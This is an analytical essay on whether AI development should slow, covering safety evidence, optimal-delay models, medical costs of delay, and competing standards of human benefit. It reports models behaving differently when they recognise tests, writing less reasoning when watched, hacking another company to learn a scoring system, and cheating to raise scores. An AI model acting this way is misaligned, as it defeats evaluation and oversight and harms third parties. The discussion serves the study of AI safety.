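The clearest safety concern is that testing has become less reliable. Rodriguez (2026) reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there might not carry over to real use. Developers also rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but Astra wrote much less of it after being told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and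 OpenAI released it anyway. Six days later, the company added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

The time that OpenAI's staff recorded on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area at the company. But that measures hours of work, and nobody has a unit for safety knowledge that would let us compare its growth with that of capability. The second premise rests on a more specific claim, that methods that gave useful answers about older models give less useful ones about newer models. The evidence from Astra supports this for testing and for reading chains of thought, but it may not be true of every method.

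### Turning time into safety

Even if safety is behind, slowing down only helps if people can use the time to catch up. Amodei thinks they could not have done so in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so there was little to study. He compares studying them to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show these faults, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. He believes that if developers spent one or two extra years on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

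The reasoning is plausible, but it could always justify waiting a little longer before slowing down, since next year's models will presumably be more useful to study than this year's. Amodei is also a bit unfair to the 2023 letter, whose signatories wanted a pause partly to write shared safety protocols and set up outside audits. Companies are now inviting in embedded evaluators for the first time, and they could have started doing so without a more capable model.

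Two studies from August 2026 test the third premise more directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known alignment failures to fix in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents repeatedly proposed training methods and data, tried them, and measured the results on several safety benchmarks at once. They found fixes for all ten failures while keeping the models' general abilities largely intact.

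The study scores a fix by how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closes. If a model starts at 60 out of 100 and a fix brings it to 94, the fix has closed 34 of the 40 missing points, or 85 percent. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while human researchers' ideas closed 20 percent. The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents could refine their methods through repeated testing and the human figure is an average over the ideas people proposed. The fixes also worked on benchmarks the agents had not optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

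This is good evidence that work can improve safety once someone has found a way to measure the problem. It also complicates the case for slowing down, since capable AI did the work. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out that human safety researchers are slow and few, so the world may have to either greatly slow frontier AI development or automate safety research. If that is right, a year of delay is most useful when AI is good enough to do much of the safety work but not yet good enough to be very dangerous. Amodei's proposed waiting period fits this idea quite well, because a company could use a new model for safety research before using it to build the next one.

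The other study, *TASTE* by Baig, Joren and Benton, covers a part of research that is harder to measure. They collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked models which of the two experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic says this judgment matters because some proposals are far more important than others, and a poor initial choice can waste a lot of time. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with the study's estimate of 77 percent for human experts and 50 percent for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by ten points in either direction, so the best model may have been barely better than chance.

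A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* reasonably complained that neither the people nor the models had a proper chance. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models used little computing power and had no web search. The benchmark also treats agreement among humans as the truth, so a model would lose points for correctly rejecting a fashionable idea. Still, a model that can't predict the judgments experts reach in ten minutes is unlikely to be ready to choose a research programme.

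The gap between the two studies matters because people may eventually rely on AI to judge whether the next AI is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety case even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone. The problem, according to a summary of the paper, is that errors are correlated, because agents share the same weights, training and data, and their research relies on shared assumptions. Suppose five checks each have a 10 percent chance of missing a fault. If the checks are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times. If they all share the same blind spot, all five will miss it one time in ten, and anyone who assumed independence would underestimate that risk by a factor of 10,000.

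People can't easily correct for this by reading everything. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated projects at Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled changes. Researchers who looked through the records often got the wrong impression, and some of the models cheated brazenly when told to raise a score.

This evidence supports a limited version of the third premise. AI can already fix measured failures quickly, and it would probably continue to do so with or without a slowdown. Working out what to measure and whether to believe the results still takes experienced people, and buying more chips can't speed up their work. Extra months would help most with that work, if companies spent the time on it.

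### The overhang objection

Some critics think a slowdown could make things more dangerous. While companies hold back, they may keep collecting chips and developing better training methods, and when the restraint ends they could use them all at once. This stock of unused capacity is called an overhang.

If compute and algorithmic efficiency kept growing at their recent rates during a one-year pause on large training runs, the first run afterwards could have about 15 times the effective compute of the last one before it. Such a pause would delay AI progress little and give people less warning, because without it AI might have reached a similar level at about the same time through several intermediate models, each of which people could have studied.

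But the stock wouldn't necessarily build up that fast. Companies buy chips because they expect to use them, and some would buy fewer if they couldn't train larger models. Others would buy them anyway to serve customers, and could switch many of them to training later. Ideas are harder to stop, but a pause on large training runs would slow them somewhat, because researchers find some improvements only by training at large scale.

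How the restraint ends matters more. Regulators could raise a cap in small steps, with a period of testing after each one, so that nobody could use the whole stock on a single model. They would have to resist heavy commercial pressure to lift the cap all at once. Pacing avoids most of the problem, because companies keep training and releasing intermediate models, only more slowly. The overhang is therefore a weak objection to what Amodei proposes, though a good one to a short, complete pause with a fixed end date.

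### Why Yudkowsky and Soares would stop altogether

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI criticise pacing from the opposite side. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI companies are trying to build systems smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make modern AI. Engineers reward behaviour during training rather than writing in a model's goals, and they mostly don't understand the inner workings of the resulting system. The two expect such a system to end up with goals that nobody intended. While it is weak, this causes odd failures that people can notice and correct. Once it is much smarter than humans, it would pursue its own aims in ways that left no room for people, and they could not stop it. Developers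 would have to get a superintelligence right on the first try, using methods they had tested only on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international halt. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts them with "incrementalists", who favour a moderate approach that maintains good relations with industry and government.

They disagree with Amodei mainly about the third premise. He thinks that studying today's models will teach developers how to control future ones. They think those lessons will fail when they are most needed. If so, an extra year or two before superintelligence would delay the danger but not help developers control it.

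The Hugging Face attack fits the first half of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument well. OpenAI wanted agents that could solve hacking problems, and it got agents that would break into another company to learn about a scoring system. But people caught the agents, read their reasoning and published a long account of what went wrong. The fixes that Chen and colleagues' agents found also worked on larger models. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that none of these systems was superintelligent, and that a model 4.7 times the size of a small one is still far from the frontier. That is true, but it means that almost no experiment on existing models could count against them, which is a reason to doubt their near-certainty.

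Amodei's November essay rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and says that people's choices determine the size of the risk. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and never explains why Anthropic would realise in time if it could not build AI safely. Anthropic has promised to stop in that case, but it would have to find out using the kinds of test that a model like Astra can recognise as tests about half the time.

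## What delay costs and what it can buy

Even if extra time makes AI safer, people will keep falling ill and dying while they wait for the benefits of better AI. Amodei started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he had become convinced that it would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research, but he still wants to slow AI down. A slowdown makes sense only if the reduction in danger from a year of waiting outweighs the benefits lost. We can use a small model to work out when it does.

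### How long to wait

Suppose developers could release a very powerful AI system today, with a probability p of a disaster that would wipe out everything the system might have brought. If they wait, safety research shrinks the remaining risk at a yearly rate k, so that after T years the risk is p·e^(−kT). Each year of waiting also loses a share b of the value of success. If success today is worth 1, waiting T years is worth about

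1 − p·e^(−kT) − bT

Waiting a little longer removes risk at the rate kp·e^(−kT). This rate is highest at the start and then falls, because there is less and less risk left to remove. The loss stays at b per year throughout. Developers should therefore wait until the two are equal:

kp·e^(−kT) = b, which gives T = ln(kp/b) / k

If kp is no greater than b, waiting loses more than it gains from the first day, and the best wait is zero.

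With an initial risk of 10 percent, a k of 0.5 (which cuts the remaining risk by about 39 percent a year) and a yearly loss of 1 percent of the value of success, waiting at first removes risk five times as fast as it loses value. The best wait is ln(5)/0.5, or about 3.2 years. By then the risk has fallen to 2 percent and the delay has lost about 3 percent of the value, so waiting has left people nearly 5 percentage points better off.

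If k is only 0.1, so that research cuts the risk by about 10 percent a year, then kp equals b and the best wait is zero. The danger and the benefits are the same as before, but research reduces the risk too slowly to justify delaying the benefits. Two people who agree that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster can therefore reasonably disagree about a pause if they disagree about how quickly safety research works.

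Very fast progress also makes the best wait short, because the work is soon done. With k at 5, the best wait is about nine months. No value of k in this example justifies waiting more than about 3.7 years. With a higher initial risk of 50 percent, even slow progress (k at 0.1) would justify waiting 16 years.

Nobody has measured k, and it probably won't stay constant. It also depends on whether companies use the time for safety. The value of b is partly an ethical question, since it depends on whose losses count and how much a richer or longer life is worth.

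### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises consumption by 10 percent, about five times the usual US growth rate, but brings a 1 or 2 percent chance of extinction. Jones says he made these risks up to show how the trade-off works.

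His utility function, which turns consumption into well-being, is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption, with today's US average set at 1. Being dead counts as zero well-being, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. The curvature, γ, describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit, but when γ is above 1, it can never rise past ū.

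Jones calibrates the model using estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. Society should keep running the AI as long as this multiple is below the growth rate divided by the risk. At 10 percent growth and 1 percent risk, it should continue until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

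If γ is 1, people reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they reach it after 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent chance. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the growth rate divided by the risk is only five. A year of life is already worth more than that for all of his values of γ, so society should never start.

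The curvature matters so much because it puts a ceiling on well-being. When γ is 2, Jones's function becomes 7 − 1/c. Infinite wealth would raise the average American's well-being from 6 today to 7, a gain of one sixth, whereas extinction would reduce it to zero.

In the richer model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and growth continues at 2 percent a year if it refuses. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

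| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For anyone with a γ of 2 or 3, living longer is worth far more than getting richer. A longer life adds years of well-being, while more wealth makes each year only slightly better because well-being in any one year has a ceiling. Jones adds a 1 percent yearly death rate to a 1 percent yearly discount on the future, for a total of 2 percent. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5 percent, which makes the future worth a third more. That gain alone would justify a 25 percent risk of losing the future altogether.

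He also finds that if people barely discount the future, halving the death rate could justify a risk of extinction above 90 percent. This is an odd result when future generations are given so much weight, and it arises because the choice in the model is now or never. A society that refuses AI gives up longer lives forever. If it could have the same AI ten years later at a lower risk, a patient society would usually wait. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk, but he leaves delay out of the model. *"The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk"* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error in those results, and with the corrected code, some pause is best in certain cases.

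### Why Bostrom gives two answers

Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, since each person faces the same odds either way. Many people think extinction is worse because it would also prevent all later generations. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that if humans could eventually settle our supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion of these future lives, even counting only biological humans.

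Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of their potential value, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Someone who accepts this still shouldn't wait forever, because a war or an engineered pandemic could end civilisation in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed such dangers against the risk from AI and was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent.

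The 10-million-year figure also depends on counting people who might never exist. Under a person-affecting view, only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view must balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk of people dying of old age before the benefits arrive, and should therefore care more about speed. He first put numbers on that balance in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which leaves out possible future generations. The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they count different people.

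In the 2026 paper, Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Taking the gamble would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of immediate death was below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

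The 97 percent, like Jones's highest figures, assumes a choice between now and never. Once people can wait for safer AI, the best course is often a delay. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these waits, before any discounting of the future:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
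| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If the initial risk is 99 percent, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and safety improves by only 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 58 years. If safety doesn't improve, the best choice is never to build it.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work), because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. He suggests that this burst would last weeks or months, followed by perhaps a year of fairly quick progress and then diminishing returns. He therefore advises moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. Amodei would begin slowing down earlier,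 since he thinks today's models already show the faults that researchers need to study.

Bostrom's formula overstates the deaths from a short delay because it assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year. He gets that rate by dividing 1 by the 40 years they have left. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. Most people are still far from old age, so a delay of two or three years would lead to about a third as many deaths as the formula implies. The gap would narrow over a longer delay as people aged.

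The table below applies these views to the minimal model, again with an initial risk of 10 percent. The 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction from another cause is only an illustration.

| What a year of delay loses | b | Best wait if k = 0.5 | Best wait if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, at Bostrom's assumed death rate | 2.5% | 1.4 years | none |
| People now alive, at the actual death rate | 0.8% | 3.7 years | 2.2 years |
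| All future people, through another extinction | 0.1% | 7.8 years | 23 years |
| All future people, through postponement alone | 0.0000001% | 35 years | 161 years |

The acceptable risk also depends on how quickly additional years lose value. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, and Bostrom allows for this by making additional years count for somewhat less, using a γ of 0.26 from health economics. For fixed lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, that would lower the acceptable risk of death only from his 97 percent to about 93 percent. Someone who cares much less about their thousandth year than their fiftieth would accept far less risk.

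The model's results also depend on what medicine can do without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people knew ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying first than they now face in a 10-year wait. He thinks medicine is more likely to achieve this if AGI is still decades away, but he doesn't estimate the probability. If existing AI can help develop treatments that slow ageing, using it for medicine would lower the risk of dying during a delay.

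Discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct or claim to endorse it all things considered. He and Jones both find that poor people have more reason than rich people to gamble on AI. Bostrom says the same of the old and the sick, many of whom would be harmed by a delay they never agreed to.

### How quickly the benefits are arriving

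These models assume that benefits follow soon after the AI that makes them possible. The best recent evidence on science is more mixed. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), written for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Google sells AI, and people aren't very good at estimating how much time a tool saves them, so the seven hours may be too high. The growing backlog is harder to dismiss because it isn't especially flattering to Google.

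*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), offers similar evidence. It analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's AI use. Among those who answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but all of them had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were not a random sample.

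AI helps less with lab experiments than with other scientific research, Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not yet be good at still hold back discovery. If testing took 80 percent of the time between an idea and a treatment, AI that did all the other work instantly would make the whole process only 25 percent faster.

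Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* argues for faster progress. The supply of trained human researchers has always limited science, but anyone with enough chips can run large numbers of AI researchers on different questions at once. Anthropic and OpenAI have also announced early results in drug development, though the newsletter calls results like these minor and preliminary. More AI researchers could also help with testing by choosing better experiments, but they can't make a patient's tumour respond sooner.

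Better diagnosis could help patients even without new drugs. Microsoft reported that its MAI-DxO system, which asks questions and orders tests, reached the right diagnosis far more often than physicians did on simulated cases. But real patients can forget symptoms, refuse a scan or get worse while waiting for one, and a correct diagnosis saves a life only when doctors act on it and have a treatment that works. The system's benefit to real patients is therefore uncertain, but hospitals could start using it without anyone training a more capable model.

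### What a year's delay would cost cancer patients

Thayer, arguing in Townhall for using AI to fight cancer, notes that the disease kills roughly 600,000 Americans a year. Each year of restraint would lead to 600,000 more deaths, or 50,000 a month, only if the next generation of AI could cure every cancer, every patient got the cure immediately, and nobody could find any of those cures with existing AI.

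Relaxing these assumptions one at a time shows how much each matters. First, if the treatments a more capable model would find could prevent half of all cancer deaths, a year's delay in getting them to patients would lead to 300,000 preventable deaths.

Clinical trials may reduce this further if promising drugs are already queuing for laboratories, trial sites and volunteers, because drugs found later would have had to wait anyway. The length of trials alone doesn't have this effect. If a drug needs eight years of trials, finding it a year later still means that patients get it a year later. Thayer thinks the bottleneck in biomedicine may now be computation, but the backlog that Codreanu and colleagues found suggests that, in many fields, it is testing. If a year's delay in AI held up treatments by only three months, the toll would fall to 75,000 lives. But a better model might shorten the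 queue by picking out drugs that are more likely to work, so the true delay to treatments could be longer.

Existing models would also stay in use. Rodriguez argues that today's AI could still transform medicine and that people have barely begun to use it. If researchers using these models could find two-thirds of the same treatments just as soon, the delay would lead to 25,000 deaths. If they could find only 5 or 10 percent, the share of AI's value that Amodei guessed would survive a freeze, the delay would still lead to about 70,000 deaths.

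All of these fractions are guesses. If a milder slowdown delayed the relevant AI by four months, the 25,000 would become about 8,000. Counting other diseases and other countries would raise the total, perhaps by a lot.

Even the full 600,000 is small next to the deaths in an extinction. The world has about 8 billion people, so a year's delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.0075 percentage points, or about one in 13,000. If superintelligence would end all death, as Bostrom's most hopeful assumptions nearly imply, a year's delay would lose about 62 million lives, and it would have to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to make up for them. If the risk is 10 percent, the delay would have to remove about a twelfth of it. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million couldn't justify even the smaller loss, because removing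 the entire risk would save fewer lives than the delay lost.

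## What counts as enhancing human life

Lives saved are a fairly safe measure of AI's worth, because almost everyone agrees that a cure for cancer would be good. Other uses are harder to judge. Suppose a company builds an AI friend that lonely teenagers love talking to, and they end up with fewer human friends. Whether the company has benefited them depends on what counts as a benefit, and philosophers and economists have never agreed on that. Anyone who wants to steer AI toward human benefit has to choose an answer, if only implicitly, because different answers call for different products.

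### Four standards of benefit

On the preference standard, people are better off when they get what they want. Economists often measure this by what people choose or pay for, so a popular product counts as beneficial unless it harms others.

The outcome standard uses things a government can measure, such as income, life expectancy or exam results. A product that people dislike can still pass if it makes them healthier.

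The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed a standard based on real freedoms, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. They call these freedoms "capabilities", a different sense of the word from the one AI researchers use. Sen points out that a person who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but could choose to eat more. A legal right alone doesn't give someone this kind of freedom, since a girl who is allowed to go to school still can't go if there is no school within reach. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including being able to live in good health, to think and imagine, to form attachments and to play.

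Under the activity standard, some things are worth doing for their own sake, such as playing music, raising a child or working out a hard problem. A company can provide groceries or even good health to people who do very little themselves, but they would have to learn the violin themselves to have that experience.

### The case against maximising preferences

The philosopher Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, suspects that the preference standard is close to a default among leading people in AI. His main example is Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), which he reads as assuming that the right act is the one that best fulfils human preferences overall.

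Tasioulas's first objection is that adding up preferences can override people's rights. If 50,000 Roman spectators each gained one unit of satisfaction from watching lions eat four Christians, and each victim lost 10,000 units, the killing would still produce a net gain of 10,000. Preferences can also come from prejudice or false information, and people who live under oppression may learn to want very little. Tasioulas thinks ethics must address what people should want, so what they already want can't be the final measure. Russell could answer some of this, because he means people's preferences about their whole future, including ones they haven't worked out yet, rather than passing wants. That helps with preferences based on mistakes, but the spectators might still want to watch the killing after careful thought.

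Tasioulas's alternative, which he calls humanistic ethics, consists of three claims. First, there are many values, and they sometimes have no common scale, so there may be several reasonable choices and no best one for a machine to find. Second, how people reach a decision matters as well as the result. Third, well-being is something people take part in, so a government that put a happiness drug in the water supply would make everyone content but, in his view, would not give them good lives.

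The best reply is that somebody has to decide what people should want, usually an official or executive who knows much less about a person's life than that person does. Experts also have a poor record of judging other people's pleasures and tools. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* mentions Socrates' worry that writing would make people lazy about remembering. A planner who shared that worry might have kept books from people who would have loved them.

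This is a strong argument about who should choose, at least for adults. It doesn't show that whatever people choose is good for them, and people often say that what they chose wasn't. The argument is also weaker when a company has shaped the preference it then satisfies, for example by designing an app to be hard to put down.

### AI companions

In the largest recent survey on AI companions, the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. In the median country, 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that companion users also described more loneliness. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that companion users had about 70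 percent higher odds of being very lonely (Pplware, *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*). If 25 percent of non-users were very lonely, those odds would mean about 36 percent of users were, not the 42.5 percent that a 70 percent higher probability would give.

Gallup's survey can't show whether AI companions make people lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to use them, or something else may cause both the loneliness and the use. Researchers could test this by giving companions to some young people at random and comparing their loneliness several months later with that of young people who weren't given one. Gallup also did not select people randomly in 14 of the 16 countries, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). The Pinterest Impact Fund supported the work, and Pinterest competes for the same young people's attention.

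Companions do reasonably well on the preference standard, since people choose them. But users aren't especially enthusiastic. In most countries, they most often gave the relationship a middling rating, and the share who rated it highly ranged from 45 percent in Australia to 12 percent in Poland. On the outcome standard, nobody yet knows whether companions help or harm.

Another result from the same survey suggests that an activity could meet one of these standards but not the other. Young people who scroll through short videos when they are lonely find it about as helpful as others find spending time with someone in person. Yet the share who are very lonely falls from 32 to 21 percent as the quality of in-person friendships rises, while people with better online-only friendships are no less lonely than people with worse ones. This is also an association, but it is a reason to doubt that what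 feels helpful in the moment will reduce loneliness in the long run.

By the freedom standard, an AI companion is good if it makes someone more able to form attachments. It might let a shy teenager rehearse a difficult conversation, or make the conversation easier to avoid. Gallup also found that 10 percent of young people without a trusted adult outside the family had no friendships of any kind it measured, compared with 2 percent of those with one. That group is small, but the result suggests that a government concerned with this freedom might do better to pay for youth workers than for chatbots.

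Tasioulas gives friendship as an example of a good that people take part in. By the activity standard, an AI companion that feels nothing for its user can't fully provide friendship, even if the user is perfectly happy. A company using the preference standard would build whatever people return to most, while one using the freedom or activity standard would build a companion that encouraged people to spend time with each other, and would count it as a success when some of them stopped needing it.

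### Schoolwork

AI can help with schoolwork by explaining the subject and setting practice questions, or by doing the work itself. A student who wants an essay finished by nine o'clock gets that from an AI that writes it. Judged by measurable outcomes, the same AI may look good or bad depending on what the school measures, because homework marks might rise while results in exams taken without AI fall. The outcome standard has this weakness in general, because a developer will improve whatever number it is judged on.

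Someone who cares about real freedoms would usually prefer the AI that explains, since an adult who can't follow or make an argument has fewer choices in life. But this standard also allows AI to do work that isn't the point of the lesson, such as reading a source aloud to a dyslexic student who may not be able to study history otherwise. The activity standard goes further than the others by giving students a reason to work through a poem or a proof even if an AI could always do it for them.

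The argument against overruling people's choices is weakest in education. Most countries make children attend school, partly because adults expect them to be glad of it later. Someone who thinks people's preferences should decide could accept this by counting what the student will want at 30, and would then mostly agree with everyone else about which AI to build.

### Mathematics

OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, published on 8 September 2026, ran to 166 pages but contained little of the explanation that mathematicians normally provide. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". Tao, one of the signatories, posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). He had not habitually opposed AI. Howlett's *25 winners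 of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* notes that he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months earlier.

The medallists argue that the goal of mathematics is understanding, and that solving famous problems was only a sign of it. This sign used to be reliable because people rarely solved such problems without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until some reached undergraduate textbooks. AI can now produce the solution without the rest of this process. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, compares this to being airdropped onto the summit of Everest instead of climbing it. Collas (2026) similarly argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that what machines produce was always the residue of mathematical work rather than its product.

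The declaration combines two claims. The first, a version of the activity standard, is that understanding matters for its own sake. The second is a prediction that mass-producing proofs could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas. The prediction may turn out to be wrong if AI learns to explain its proofs well and suggest good new problems, but someone who values working things out would still have lost something.

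Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, writes that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that, while others mainly want to understand and solve problems to get there. He declined to sign the letter partly because he didn't want to tell many colleagues, or himself, that they had the wrong temperament. He does agree that people learn a lot by trying to solve problems. When he was about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers and later understood that subject much better than he otherwise would have.

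Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that navigators once worked hard to find their longitude, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since Nguyen's employer builds these systems and the medallists owe their standing to a skill that AI is making less scarce. The longitude example works because sailors wanted to know where they were and few did the calculation for pleasure, whereas many mathematicians do mathematics partly because they love it.

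M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher who replied alongside Nguyen, agrees that understanding matters more than results. But he says universities spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published, and that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing them. His criticism is fair, because universities were using the outcome standard, with papers as the measure, long before AI companies were.

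Younger mathematicians may have the most to lose. The medallists write that they often suggest problems to students mainly to develop their skills, and a student whose problem AI solves first may find it harder to build a career. This matters most for the freedom standard, because few people can spend years on a hard problem unless someone pays them, and universities may pay fewer people if machines supply the theorems. AI still doesn't prevent anyone from doing mathematics, just as chess programs don't prevent anyone from playing chess. The preference standard gives these researchers little protection, because they are far outnumbered by the engineers, scientists and companies who would welcome more theorems. The outcome standard also favours the AI, unless the medallists are right about the fertile ground.

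### Results and activities

All four standards favour curing disease. Sick people want to recover, recovery is easy to measure, and illness takes away freedoms and the strength to do worthwhile things. Hardly anyone values having cancer for the experience of fighting it. Tasioulas says patients may not much care whether a person or an AI diagnoses cancer, as long as the diagnosis is accurate.

Even in medicine, the standards can lead to different priorities. If a company measures preferences by what people will pay, it may work on baldness before malaria, because bald people in rich countries have more money than most people with malaria. Malaria would come first under both the outcome and freedom standards.

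The standards lead to different conclusions when people care about who does something as well as whether it gets done. Tasioulas contrasts cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. An AI judge might be less biased than a human one, but he thinks a defendant would lose something by being sentenced by a machine that can't be held accountable and doesn't share in human solidarity. He also sees work as one of the main ways people take part in building a good life, so he thinks a basic income would not fully replace it. He would rather AI improved jobs than removed them.

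People also disagree about which activities belong in this group. The University of Edinburgh quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who thinks through his mathematical ideas without AI and compares them to children he must raise himself. Another mathematician might happily hand the same work to AI and spend the time with family.

### Whether a government can take sides

This disagreement raises the liberal neutrality objection to any public body directing AI toward good lives. The philosopher John Rawls argued that reasonable people will always disagree about what makes a life good, so a government shouldn't base its policies on one answer. If a ministry funded AI only for people who wanted to understand things for themselves, it would be taxing everyone to support an ideal that many reject, including plenty of mathematicians, on Gowers's account.

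Rawls cared more about a government's reasons for a policy than about the policy's effects, since every policy makes some ways of life easier than others. A ministry could therefore pay for AI tutors that explain, on the ground that all citizens need to reason and earn a living, whatever they believe. It would have more trouble justifying support for human mathematicians by saying that understanding is one of the highest human goods.

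Tasioulas notes a standard reply, that Rawls also takes a position on ethics because respect for people who disagree is itself an ethical value. That is true but gives a ministry little guidance, since someone can think respect is required without thinking mathematics is noble. Nussbaum's more practical answer is that governments should secure freedoms and let people decide whether to use them, so that someone with enough food can still choose to fast. Ronald Dworkin similarly argued that a liberal state may subsidise the arts to keep a rich range of choices open for later generations, without ruling on which choice is best. By the same reasoning, a government could pay for some people to go on doing mathematics themselves, because children can't take it up if nobody is left to teach it.

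Under Dworkin's argument, a government still has to judge which skills are more valuable than others. It can't preserve every skill, and few people would want it to train navigators to find their longitude by hand. Leaving everything to the market isn't neutral in its effects either, because companies then build for whoever can pay.

So a public body can't be completely neutral, but it can be much more careful about banning things than about funding them. A taxpayer who dislikes a subsidised tutor loses a little money and can still use something else, whereas a ban on AI companions for adults takes the choice away from those who want one. Such a ban would need good evidence of harm, which the Gallup survey doesn't provide.

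## Ways to redirect AI toward human benefit

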